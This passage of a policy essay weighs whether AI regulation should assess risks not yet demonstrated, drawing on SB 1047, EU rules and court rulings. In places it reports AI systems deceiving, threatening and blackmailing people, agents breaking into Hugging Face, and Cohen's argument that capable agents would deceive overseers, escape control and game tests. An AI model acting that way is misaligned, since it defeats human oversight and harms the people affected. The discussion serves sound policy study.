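People can imagine any number of harms, and legislators who hear a frightening story may feel pressure to act on it. An evidence requirement gives them a principled reason to refuse. Without one, its defenders say, rules accumulate and large companies benefit, because compliance costs do not fall in proportion to a company's size. An assessment that costs €5 million a year takes 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns €10 billion, but half if it earns €10 million. Developers of open models face an additional problem because they cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

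Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that SB 1047 could help large AI companies stay dominant and discourage developers from releasing models openly. They thought the bill's main functions lacked a sound basis in evidence, and preferred to control the physical tools needed to make weapons. Supporters of the EU code expected the rules for the most advanced models to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted that this would last, because small teams were increasingly building models as good as the best.

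In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom also wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

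Newsom wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", presumably a study of where AI's abilities are heading. Such a study has to include forecasts as well as observed harms. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working on this with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the group he convened, counts prediction and analysis as part of evidence-based policymaking, along with observed harms.

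Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* also points out that the bill would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Such a threshold protects small companies without requiring proof of harm first, but as Newsom noted, a cheap model may also be dangerous. Lowering the threshold would again burden small developers, which is Hugging Face's concern, so legislators have to choose between wider coverage and a lighter burden on those developers.

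An evidence requirement can favour large companies too. They have the most information about their own models, and if regulation requires proof of harm, they have a reason not to look for it. Legislators could also set a weaker requirement than demonstrated harm, such as a risk model that gives reasons for each step. This would exclude bare conjecture, as some legal tests already do, but still include well-argued dangers.

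### Policy that produces evidence

In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan and Li, published a different proposal in *Science*. They agree that evidence should guide AI policy, but also want policy to produce evidence. What counts as evidence varies between fields. Health policy relies heavily on randomised trials, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. Bommasani and his co-authors warn that tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and Stephen Casper and co-authors also see this danger in calls for evidence-based AI policy.

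Bommasani and his co-authors distinguish harms that AI already causes, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from those with only partial evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. The Center for Data Innovation would concentrate developers' duties on the first group. The *Science* authors treat experts' disagreement about the second group as a reason to investigate it sooner. They recommend that governments:

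- encourage companies to test models before release, with help from outsiders, and make clear the conditions under which the tests took place;
- require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials;
- monitor harm after release, with clear rules on who must report what;
- protect independent researchers who test models in good faith, since companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits.

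They also favour safeguards that work however much AI turns out to add to the risk, such as stronger checks by companies that sell biological materials. They want researchers to develop if-then rules, so that people who disagree about when a danger will appear can agree now on how to respond.

This proposal is incompatible with a strict limit on assessment, because companies would investigate and disclose information about risks that nobody has yet demonstrated. It also reveals a tension in Microsoft's position. Microsoft asked the EU to require reports only of confirmed serious incidents, not near misses. That would save staff time, but it would make the already poor records of near misses even worse. Transformer suggested that anyone who calls for evidence-based regulation should say which evidence would persuade them to act.

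### Which claims the arguments support

The five arguments support different parts of the limiting rule, and some support only a weaker version of a claim.

| Argument | Claims it supports | Where the support stops |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tests give false assurance | The testing claim, as far as it concerns compulsory tests and scores | A developer can still give an honest estimate with its uncertainties |
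| Specialists are scarce | The testing claim, as a reason to postpone expensive studies | Setting priorities requires a rough estimate of each risk |
| Companies need predictable duties | The testing and safeguard claims, where nobody can say what would count as compliance | A precise duty can cover a speculative risk |
| Extinction probabilities are unreliable | The trigger claim, for costly restrictions that rest on those probabilities | Cheap measures, and risks with usable data, are unaffected |
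| Weak fears can become rules | The listing and trigger claims | A well-argued pathway may be enough evidence for a place on the list |

The listing claim has the least support. Only the argument about weak fears applies to it directly, and that argument justifies excluding conjecture, which is a much lower bar than requiring demonstrated harm. The trigger claim has more support, because the unreliability of extinction forecasts is also a reason against costly restrictions.

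## The case for assessing risks that cannot yet be measured

Supporters of the limiting rule mostly take the existing evidence as given and consider what duties it can support. Opponents ask where that evidence comes from and what happens if evidence arrives too late. Their four main arguments depend on an AI disaster being possible, but they don't depend on it being likely.

### Gaps in the evidence are not random

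Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the evidence about AI is a biased sample:

1. Under the limiting rule, developers' duties follow the evidence that already exists.
2. That evidence depends on what companies disclose, what is easy to study and what has happened before, as well as on how large the risks are.
3. A lack of evidence about a risk is therefore a poor guide to its size.
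4. So the rule will keep leaving out the same kinds of risk, including some large ones.

The second premise has good support. In February 2023, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat deceived and threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Some harms are also much easier to study than others. Developers can train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about an ethnic group and easily check the result. The same model may still describe the group in subtly less favourable language, which is harder to detect.

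A harm without precedent leaves no record. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the reasoning used earlier for clean test records, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%. But *Challenger* is an awkward example because there was evidence of the danger. Engineers had found damaged rocket seals after earlier shuttle flights and had warned against launching in the cold, but managers gave this evidence too little weight.

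One objection is that bias could also make the published evidence overstate the risks. An experiment in which a model blackmails somebody makes headlines, while one in which nothing happens may never be published. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats missing evidence as a sign of danger, but the argument doesn't rely on that assumption. Unreliable evidence is a reason to investigate, whether it overstates or understates the risks. The argument therefore counts against the listing and testing claims, but gives much less support to costly restrictions.

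### How well the tobacco comparison fits

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They put three similar-sounding statements side by side without naming the speakers: a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965, Fred Singer's case against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren's 2024 letter against SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

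Parts of the comparison fit well. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their products, pay for a lot of the research and can gain from delay. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of their AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. This figure shows close ties, but it doesn't measure how much they affect results.

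But tobacco is a poor model for an undemonstrated risk. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the industry was disputing a harm that researchers had already demonstrated. The case shows the danger of letting an industry decide when the evidence is sufficient, but it doesn't help us judge whether harms that nobody has observed are real. Climate change is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted damage before anyone detected it. However, they had a physical theory of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and nobody has an equivalent theory of how people might lose control of AI.

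Another difference, Hiscott points out, is that some leading figures in AI warn about the technology their own companies are building. She adds that, on a cynical reading, the warnings make these companies look like the only ones who can solve the problem, which would give them more control over their own regulation.

The similar wording is the weakest evidence, because people also ask for more evidence when an alarm is false, and they would have been right to do so if somebody had proposed a law against GPT-2. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 paper that called for evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. That is a good reason to read the paper carefully, but many of the same people, including Bommasani, later proposed that policy should produce evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want.

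### Irreversible harms

The second argument for early assessment is that some AI harms lack one or both of the features that let car makers learn about many faults from accidents. The first few crashes do little harm compared with what would follow if nobody acted, and after an investigation the manufacturer can still recall the cars and improve the design. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, and an epidemic can spread after its cause is known. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2024, also listed an irreversible loss of human control among the risks of advanced AI. If the first clear case of a harm is itself the disaster, assessing only risks that have already been demonstrated can't prevent it.

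Every loss is irreversible in one sense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. He suggests two narrower, more useful meanings. One concerns losses that differ in kind from others, such as the extinction of a species. The other comes from economics and concerns "option value", the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Withholding a model's weights for six months has option value because the company can still publish them afterwards, whereas it can't take them back after publishing them. That value may or may not outweigh the drawbacks of the delay.

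In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. He calls this attitude "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

Precaution causes permanent losses too. If a delayed model would have helped doctors find a treatment, the deaths of patients in the meantime cannot be reversed. Irreversibility also does not always make action urgent. Sunstein cites a 2000 estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that putting off emissions cuts for ten years would cost very little, though he notes that support for waiting had fallen every year since. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports comparing what each choice would make impossible, and for how long, but it does not by itself show that the release should wait.

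A second objection is that smaller incidents may give warning of a disaster, as the agent break-ins of 2026 may have done. This is plausible for some risks, but people have to recognise the early incidents, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that has already written down how a harm might develop is more likely to recognise its first stages.

### Agents that are too capable to test

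The third argument concerns risks for which more testing may never be enough. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, consider what they call long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer the plan that they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to get more of it. The argument runs:

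1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind will be very good at obtaining reward.
2. People who can switch it off or change its reward threaten its supply, so the agent has an incentive to deceive them and escape their control if it can.
3. As explained earlier, a test of such an agent is dangerous if the chance to escape is real, and uninformative if the chance is fake, because a sufficiently capable agent will notice.
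4. Testing the agent's behaviour is therefore unlikely to reveal the danger safely.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The second premise is the most contested. Cohen explained the earlier work behind it in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He presents the conclusion as applying only to agents that meet certain conditions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and must gather information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by interfering with the process that supplies the reward, and it must lose little by experimenting with that process. Finally, it must have some course of action that is likely to succeed. Cohen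 makes no claim about how likely people are to build such agents. He described the chatbots of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came mainly from imitating human text.

The interviewer asked whether researchers could trick the agent with a convincing simulation. Cohen replied that this might work for years, and that hundreds of papers might show it working on the best agents of the day. But it would fail as soon as an agent recognised the trick. Researchers could learn nothing from the earlier successes about agents able to recognise it.

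Recent evidence partly supports the argument. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. Tests of capable agents have also proved dangerous, as in the Hugging Face break-in that MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes. But Claude Mythos 5 attacked in tests that it often described as simulations, so tests can still catch bad behaviour in current models. The argument is about more capable agents that would consistently hide such behaviour, and nobody knows when developers will have them.

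Assessors can also use evidence that does not come from behaviour. Cohen has proposed a design in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and receives reward only until the door opens. Such an agent would have no reason to influence the outside world, because any effects there would come too late to change its reward. An assessor could check this by examining the design, without tempting the agent to escape. The design would be inconvenient for many businesses, but it shows that an assessor without a valid test can still ask how developers trained an agent, what they reward it for and what it can access.

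Banning these agents needs more support than assessing them does. Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless agents, but he thinks waiting for a precise boundary would be too dangerous for society. Someone who disagrees with him can still find it strange that, under the limiting rule's testing claim, a developer would not have to assess an agent's tendency to escape once the agent had become too capable to test.

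### A reward for not building tests

The fourth argument is that exempting risks nobody can measure gives developers a reason not to create tests for them. Suppose a test for some danger would cost €2 million to develop and has a 20% chance of revealing a problem that requires €50 million of safeguards. Under such an exemption, a developer that builds the test can expect to pay €12 million (2 + 0.2 × 50), while one that doesn't build it pays nothing. This incentive matters because developers are often the people best placed to create the test.

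Casper and colleagues describe a similar incentive in ordinary product liability. They quote legal guidance warning companies that an opposing lawyer may later show a jury an engineer's email about a possible design fault. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, internal communication about risks helped the company's opponents in court. Casper and colleagues expect companies to avoid recording dangers unless the law requires a record.

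AI companies, however, have built many tests that no law required, and some have published alarming results. Reputation, fear of liability and real concern give them reasons to do so. Governments and independent groups such as METR also build tests. So the incentive not to investigate doesn't stop research altogether. The evidence that companies suppress records of danger also comes mostly from other industries. But under an exemption, a company that investigates takes on costs that a less careful competitor avoids.

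The incentive would reverse if the developer had to install the safeguards until it could show that they were unnecessary. Skipping the test would then cost €50 million, while building it would still cost €12 million on average. But the developer would profit from a test that finds nothing, so outsiders would have to check the test. The rule would also be unfair if nobody could build a valid test at a reasonable price.

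### When to study and when to act

The four arguments do not settle whether to study an uncertain risk first or take precautions at once. An invented example shows what the choice depends on. There is a 2% chance that a harm costing €100 billion will happen unless somebody prevents it. A precaution costs €1 billion and prevents the harm completely. A study costs €0.1 billion and shows conclusively whether the harm would happen without the precaution.

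Let *p* be the chance that the harm is real, *H* its cost, *C* the cost of the precaution and *S* the cost of the study. In billions of euros, the expected costs are:

- doing nothing: *pH* = 0.02 × 100 = 2
- acting now: *C* = 1
- studying first, and acting only if the harm is real: *S* + *pC* = 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.12

Studying first is by far the cheapest, because there is a 98% chance that it makes the precaution unnecessary. But this assumes that the harm waits for the study to finish. Let *q* be the chance that a real harm strikes before the study reports. Studying first then costs

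*S* + *p*[*qH* + (1 − *q*)*C*] = 0.1 + 0.02[100*q* + (1 − *q*)] = 0.12 + 1.98*q*

This equals the cost of acting now when 0.12 + 1.98*q* = 1, which gives *q* = 0.88/1.98, or about 44%. Above that, acting now is cheaper. In general, the break-even value is

*q* = (*C* − *S* − *pC*) / *p*(*H* − *C*)

If a real harm were equally likely to occur at any time, and took five years on average to occur, it would happen before a one-year study ended about 18% of the time (1 − e^(−1/5)) and before a three-year study ended about 45% of the time. The second figure is just past the break-even point.

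The 2% is the figure that people are most likely to dispute, so the next table varies it. Costs are in billions of euros.

| Chance that the harm is real | Do nothing | Act now | Study first, if *q* = 0 | Studying first is cheapest until *q* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.101 | Never cheapest |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.105 | 80% |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 44% |
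| 5% | 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 8% |

If the probability of harm is 0.5%, a study that is likely to come too late is worse than doing nothing. From 1% upwards, the alternative to such a study is to act now. If the harm can't occur during the study, studying first is the best choice for any probability between about 0.1% and 90%. So two people who put the risk at 0.5% and 10% can agree to fund a study, though they will disagree about how long it may take. The limiting rule would require neither the study nor the precaution, and at 2% doing nothing is the worst of the three choices.

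A study may also finish in time but fail to detect a real harm. The cost is then the same as if the harm had struck early, so the 44% limit applies to the combined probability of both failures. A temporary precaution may be available while the study runs. If it costs €0.2 billion and works fully, the total cost is €0.32 billion (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.02) however soon the harm might strike. Once *q* exceeds about 10%, this is better than studying alone. The example does not help when no study would be informative, which Cohen and colleagues expect for the most capable agents.

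### Precaution has its own risks

The temporary precaution looks attractive partly because the example includes no harm from precaution other than its price. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that people who favour precaution routinely leave out such harms. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. But regulating and doing nothing can both endanger people, so the strong principle, applied consistently, would forbid every choice. Sunstein therefore calls it "paralyzing". For instance, a developer who withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws keeps it from criminals, but also from the people who would have used it to repair those flaws.

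Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than missed benefits, and they fear dangers that come easily to mind. They also consider how bad an outcome would be but not how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect.

Sunstein's target is the strong form of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration uses the weaker form described earlier, and applies it only to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and compares precaution to insurance. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* adds that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. It compares drilling more offshore oil wells with saving energy,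 which it says has no appreciable risk.

A good assessment would estimate both the harm from releasing a model and the harm from delaying it, because nobody can tell whether the two are equal otherwise. Sunstein's objection is therefore strong against restricting AI because of a single frightening possibility. It also counts against limiting assessment to risks that can already be measured, because a regulator who ignores every unmeasured risk takes the same narrow view that Sunstein criticises.

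### Very small chances of very large harms

Expected-cost reasoning is also weak because anyone who wants a restriction could justify it by imagining a larger disaster, since nobody can check very small probabilities. If the harm in the example were €100 trillion, a chance of one in 100,000 would justify the €1 billion precaution, and a chance of about one in a million would justify the study. An opponent could use the same reasoning against the restriction by imagining that it would delay an invention that saves humanity.

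Assessors can reduce this problem but not remove it. They can require an argument for how the AI model could lead to the harm before spending much on a scenario, and match their spending to how well the scenario is supported. A few days of work by specialists might be enough to reject a weak scenario or justify a proper study. A very expensive restriction should need stronger support than a disputed probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Assessors would still have to judge how much support is enough, but they can distinguish a 2% probability that experts can debate using evidence from a one-in-a-million probability that somebody has made up.

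### Early rules can preserve bad methods

Early rules may also fix a poor method in place. The EU's training-compute threshold began to look outdated within about a year, and companies may keep running a weak test only because a law requires it. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power and training cost can be poor measures of danger, but they defend such thresholds for rules that require only registration or documentation. The worst result, they argue, is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible. That is more convincing for a large company than for the small developers Hugging Face was worried about. Later work has proposed other bases for regulation. *Position* (2025), for example, argues that rules for AI agents should depend on the sequences of actions the agents carry out autonomously.

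A legislature can reduce this danger by requiring a result, such as a reasoned account of the main pathways to harm, and leaving the method to guidance that officials can update. It can also set an end date for the requirement, so that somebody has to defend the method again.

### Rules designed to produce evidence

Some proposals avoid the choice between waiting and restricting. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, they argue, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule supplies the evidence. They propose 15 objectives:

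| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Expertise outside the companies | Government AI institutes; registration of advanced models; independent risk assessments |
| Records kept by developers | Basic facts and intended uses of each model; internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; reports on use and effects after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
| Scrutiny of the records | Redacted access for the public and full access for authorities; comparison with other developers' records in court |
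| Signs of trouble | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

The court comparison is meant to stop the records from becoming a formality. A developer would know that, after an accident, a judge could compare its risk assessment with its competitors'. Developers would also have less incentive to write nothing down, because a missing record would count against them.

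Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that this work is burdensome by saying that large developers have already promised to do much of it. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such evidence.

However, the proposal would allow a developer to produce an internal risk assessment that covers only the risks it already knows how to measure. This is possible even though Casper and colleagues describe the objectives as "risk-agnostic", meaning that they apply whatever the risk turns out to be. The rule would produce evidence about the neglected risks only if it also required developers to list plausible harms that they can't test for and explain what they did about each.

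### Commitments that wait for a warning sign

If-then commitments, introduced earlier, are another middle position. People who expect the danger next year and people who expect it never to arrive can accept the same commitment, because the second group expects it to impose very little burden. The response is also ready in advance, so protection can follow the evidence sooner.

This works only if someone is looking for the warning sign and it appears early enough for people to respond before the harm. That person also needs enough independence to report the sign when the response would be expensive. In the decision example, a sign that usually appears two years before the harm is of little use if the precaution takes three years to put in place.

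These conditions are hard to meet for unmeasured risks. If the sign is a test result and nobody has built the test, the commitment never takes effect, and developers still have the same reason not to build it. If the sign is bad behaviour, the agents that Cohen and colleagues worry about might hide it. Cohen suggests using signs that an agent can't easily conceal, such as the resources and type of training used to make it. A developer could also agree that if nobody had produced a valid test by a certain date, or before a model reached a certain size, the safeguards would apply until somebody did.

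## What safety law requires when evidence or safeguards are missing

Lawmakers dealt with missing evidence and missing safeguards long before general-purpose AI existed. In disputes over ski resorts, animal feed, beef and benzene, courts had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it must study a risk or may restrict it. Laws on factory air and car exhaust raised the question of whether a government can require protection that nobody yet knows how to provide. Most of these laws would not bind a court in an AI case, but they show what legislators and judges have found workable.

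### The US rule on incomplete information

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires US federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they carry out or permit a project that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies often lack some of the facts, and in 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued a binding rule on what they must do about it. An agency had to obtain the missing information if it was essential to the decision and the cost was not exorbitant. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

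*Worst Case Analyses*, a law journal article, describes a case about an oil port planned in Galveston Bay, Texas. In 1983 a federal appeals court required the US Army Corps of Engineers to analyse a spill of a tanker's entire cargo there, although this was a remote possibility.

In 1983, CEQ suggested that agencies apply the worst-case requirement only to harms above some minimum probability, but it withdrew the idea after critics objected that this would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. Three years later it dropped the requirement, explaining in the Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal, that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", since someone can always think of a worse scenario.

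The 1986 rule kept the duty to obtain affordable information. If essential information was still missing, the agency had to take four steps:

1. State that the information is missing.
2. Explain why it matters for evaluating reasonably foreseeable harm.
3. Summarise the credible scientific evidence that does exist.
4. Evaluate the harm, using theories or research methods that scientists generally accept.

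The rule expressly covered low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason". Courts developed this last principle, which says that an agency need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

In its replies to public comments, CEQ said that missing information was enough to trigger the duty, so an agency could not keep silent about a serious danger merely because it lacked data. The analysis that followed had to rest on credible science and report responsible minority views among scientists. The agency did not have to state a probability, though CEQ encouraged it to do so where the figure was fairly reliable. CEQ refused to prescribe a method such as formal risk assessment, partly because scientific progress might soon make it outdated. A developer under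 such a rule would have to list well-founded risks that nobody has demonstrated and analyse them without a direct test, both of which the listing and testing claims would allow it to skip.

The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents argued that the agency had not properly assessed the effect on a herd of mule deer. An appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously reversed that decision, holding that NEPA had never required worst-case analysis and that CEQ had good reason to replace its worst-case requirement with a rule that put less emphasis on highly speculative harms.

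The judgment also shows that a duty to assess may require little once the assessment is done. Justice Stevens wrote in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens* that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once it had followed the procedure, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to disappear. It had to discuss possible safeguards in reasonable detail but did not need a finished plan for them.

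The 1986 rule is no longer in force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told CEQ to issue binding regulations. CEQ then removed all its NEPA regulations, and *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026) confirmed the removal. CEQ acted because it may lack the authority to bind other agencies without such an order, not because it had rejected the test for unlikely catastrophes. That test had stayed almost unchanged until then, as the last wording in FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* shows. NEPA itself still requires impact statements, but agencies now write their own procedures, and the Department of the Interior (2026) has moved most of its own into a handbook. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies' judgements in impact statements.

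### Antibiotics in animal feed

NEPA only requires agencies to study a risk. The European Union went further with virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Denmark feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, spread to people and make related human medicines less effective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the new Danish evidence did not show an immediate danger to public health in Denmark. EU ministers still banned the additive in December 1998, and its manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban in court.

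The resulting judgment, the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), allows a government to take a precautionary measure before anyone is harmed and without "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk". But the government may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk. The quoted wording comes from *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law.

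Pfizer lost on every point, according to the summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. The court allowed ministers to reject their scientific committee's conclusion because they had given scientific reasons of comparable quality. The EU's AI code cites the same precautionary principle in its recitals.

### Hormones in beef

The EU did less well before the World Trade Organization (WTO). It had banned beef from cattle given any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained that the ban was an unjustified trade barrier. A WTO agreement on food safety requires countries to base such measures on a risk assessment. *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) is the decision of the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes.

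The Appellate Body ruled that a risk need not reach a minimum size before a government may act on it. A government may also rely on the views of a minority of qualified scientists and consider how people will misuse a product. But the Appellate Body did not accept that a risk exists merely because science can never prove that a substance will always be harmless. Everything carries that uncertainty, so treating it as a risk would justify banning any product.

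The EU lost because its evidence was too general. Several of its studies examined whether the hormones, or the groups of chemicals they belong to, could cause cancer, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, did address the residues and put the risk from the added oestrogens at between zero and one in a million. The Appellate Body found this insufficient because his opinion did not rest on his own studies of such meat and other experts disagreed. For one of the six hormones, the WTO panel had found no publicly available safety study.

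The European Commission welcomed the decision because the Appellate Body had overturned two of the three findings against the EU. But the requirement for a risk assessment remained. The EU kept the ban anyway, and the United States and Canada responded with tariffs on European goods.

### Benzene in factories

The US Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision requires more of a regulator. Benzene is a chemical used in fuels and solvents, and doctors knew that high exposure caused leukaemia. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but it assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe and chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve.

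The justices struck down the new limit by five votes to four, without a majority agreeing on the reasons. The leading opinion, again by Stevens, held that OSHA first had to show that existing exposure more likely than not posed a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand. OSHA had to address how large the risk was, but it did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

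Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in his dissent that this made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA might be unable to act on a danger that nobody could yet estimate. OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of how many workers would die at each level. The old limit had applied for nine more years while the agency prepared a stronger case.

### Between proof and conjecture

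These authorities disagree on a good deal, but none of them requires proof that the harm will happen, and none accepts mere conjecture.

| Authority | What the evidence had to justify | What the government did not need | What was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on missing information (1986) | Describing and evaluating a possible catastrophe | A high or even a known probability | Pure conjecture |
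| Pfizer (2002) | Banning a feed additive | Conclusive evidence, or harm that had already happened | A purely hypothetical risk |
| Hormones (1998) | Restricting imports | A minimum size of risk, or agreement among scientists | General studies that did not examine the use in question |
| Benzene (1980) | A binding limit on exposure | Scientific certainty | Assuming harm at low exposure without showing that the risk was significant |

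The US rule and Pfizer come closest to a common standard, which requires a credible scientific basis. This means a reasoned account of how the harm could occur, with main steps that specialists can check against data or accepted theory. The standard does not require that anyone has observed the harm or that a test exists to measure the risk. Hormones is broadly compatible with it but stricter about which studies count. Benzene also allows incomplete science, but it requires a further judgement about the size of the risk before a regulator imposes a limit.

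Some of these differences come from what the government wanted to do. An impact statement describes a danger without restricting anyone's freedom, so it makes sense to require less evidence for it than for a ban. Other differences are about who should decide. The EU court mostly left the scientific judgement to the ministers, whereas the WTO Appellate Body examined more closely whether the studies supported the ban. In the Benzene case, the justices disagreed about whether workers or employers should bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty.

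The risk that an AI model helps a novice make a biological weapon would meet the common standard. Researchers can describe the steps, and models do well on written virology questions and have improved people's plans in small trials. Under a rule like the 1986 US one, assessors would have to state that nobody can ethically test the final outcome, explain why this matters, and estimate the risk using a risk model and expert judgement. They would also have to report the laboratory trial in which models gave novices no clear benefit.

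It is less certain that the same evidence would justify a costly restriction. Under the Hormones ruling, an opponent could argue that quiz scores, like the EU's general cancer studies, are not specific enough, because the quizzes do not examine laboratory work. The trial that does examine it concerns older models. Under Benzene, a regulator would also have to show that the risk is significant, and the examples in that case fit this kind of harm badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought that AI with the skills of top virologists would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Counting 100,000 deaths for each epidemic, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about one in seven million for each of the world's eight billion people. That looks negligible beside the one in a thousand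 used as an example in Benzene. The Benzene test was designed for the danger to an individual worker, so it can make a disaster that strikes everybody at once look small.

An example of a risk that fails is that thousands of copies of a translation program might secretly agree to shut down a country's power grid. Each copy runs on a laptop without an internet connection and can only display text. No experiment or theory explains how the copies would exchange messages or reach the grid. Being unable to prove the scenario impossible does not make the case for it any stronger, as the WTO Appellate Body explained about food. A developer could reject this scenario in a sentence. If the developer later gave the copies internet access and tools for running other computers, the conclusion might change, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate through an improvised message board.

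### When no safeguard exists yet

A government may have good evidence of a danger but no way to prevent it. US workplace law takes what lawyers call a feasibility approach, in which the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In 1981 the Supreme Court interpreted "feasible" as "capable of being done", and held that OSHA did not have to weigh the benefits of an exposure limit against its costs.

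Even this approach lets regulators require more than existing methods can achieve. In 1974 OSHA limited vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastic, to 1 part per million. The plastics industry argued that it could not meet the limit, and a study for the industry estimated that a shutdown could eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs. A federal appeals court upheld the limit and said OSHA could require improvements that manufacturers had not yet developed. Within about two years most plants were complying, partly because one producer had invented a way to clean its reactors without sending workers inside. In a later case about lead, another appeals court asked only whether typical firms had a reasonable prospect of developing the necessary controls for most of their operations.

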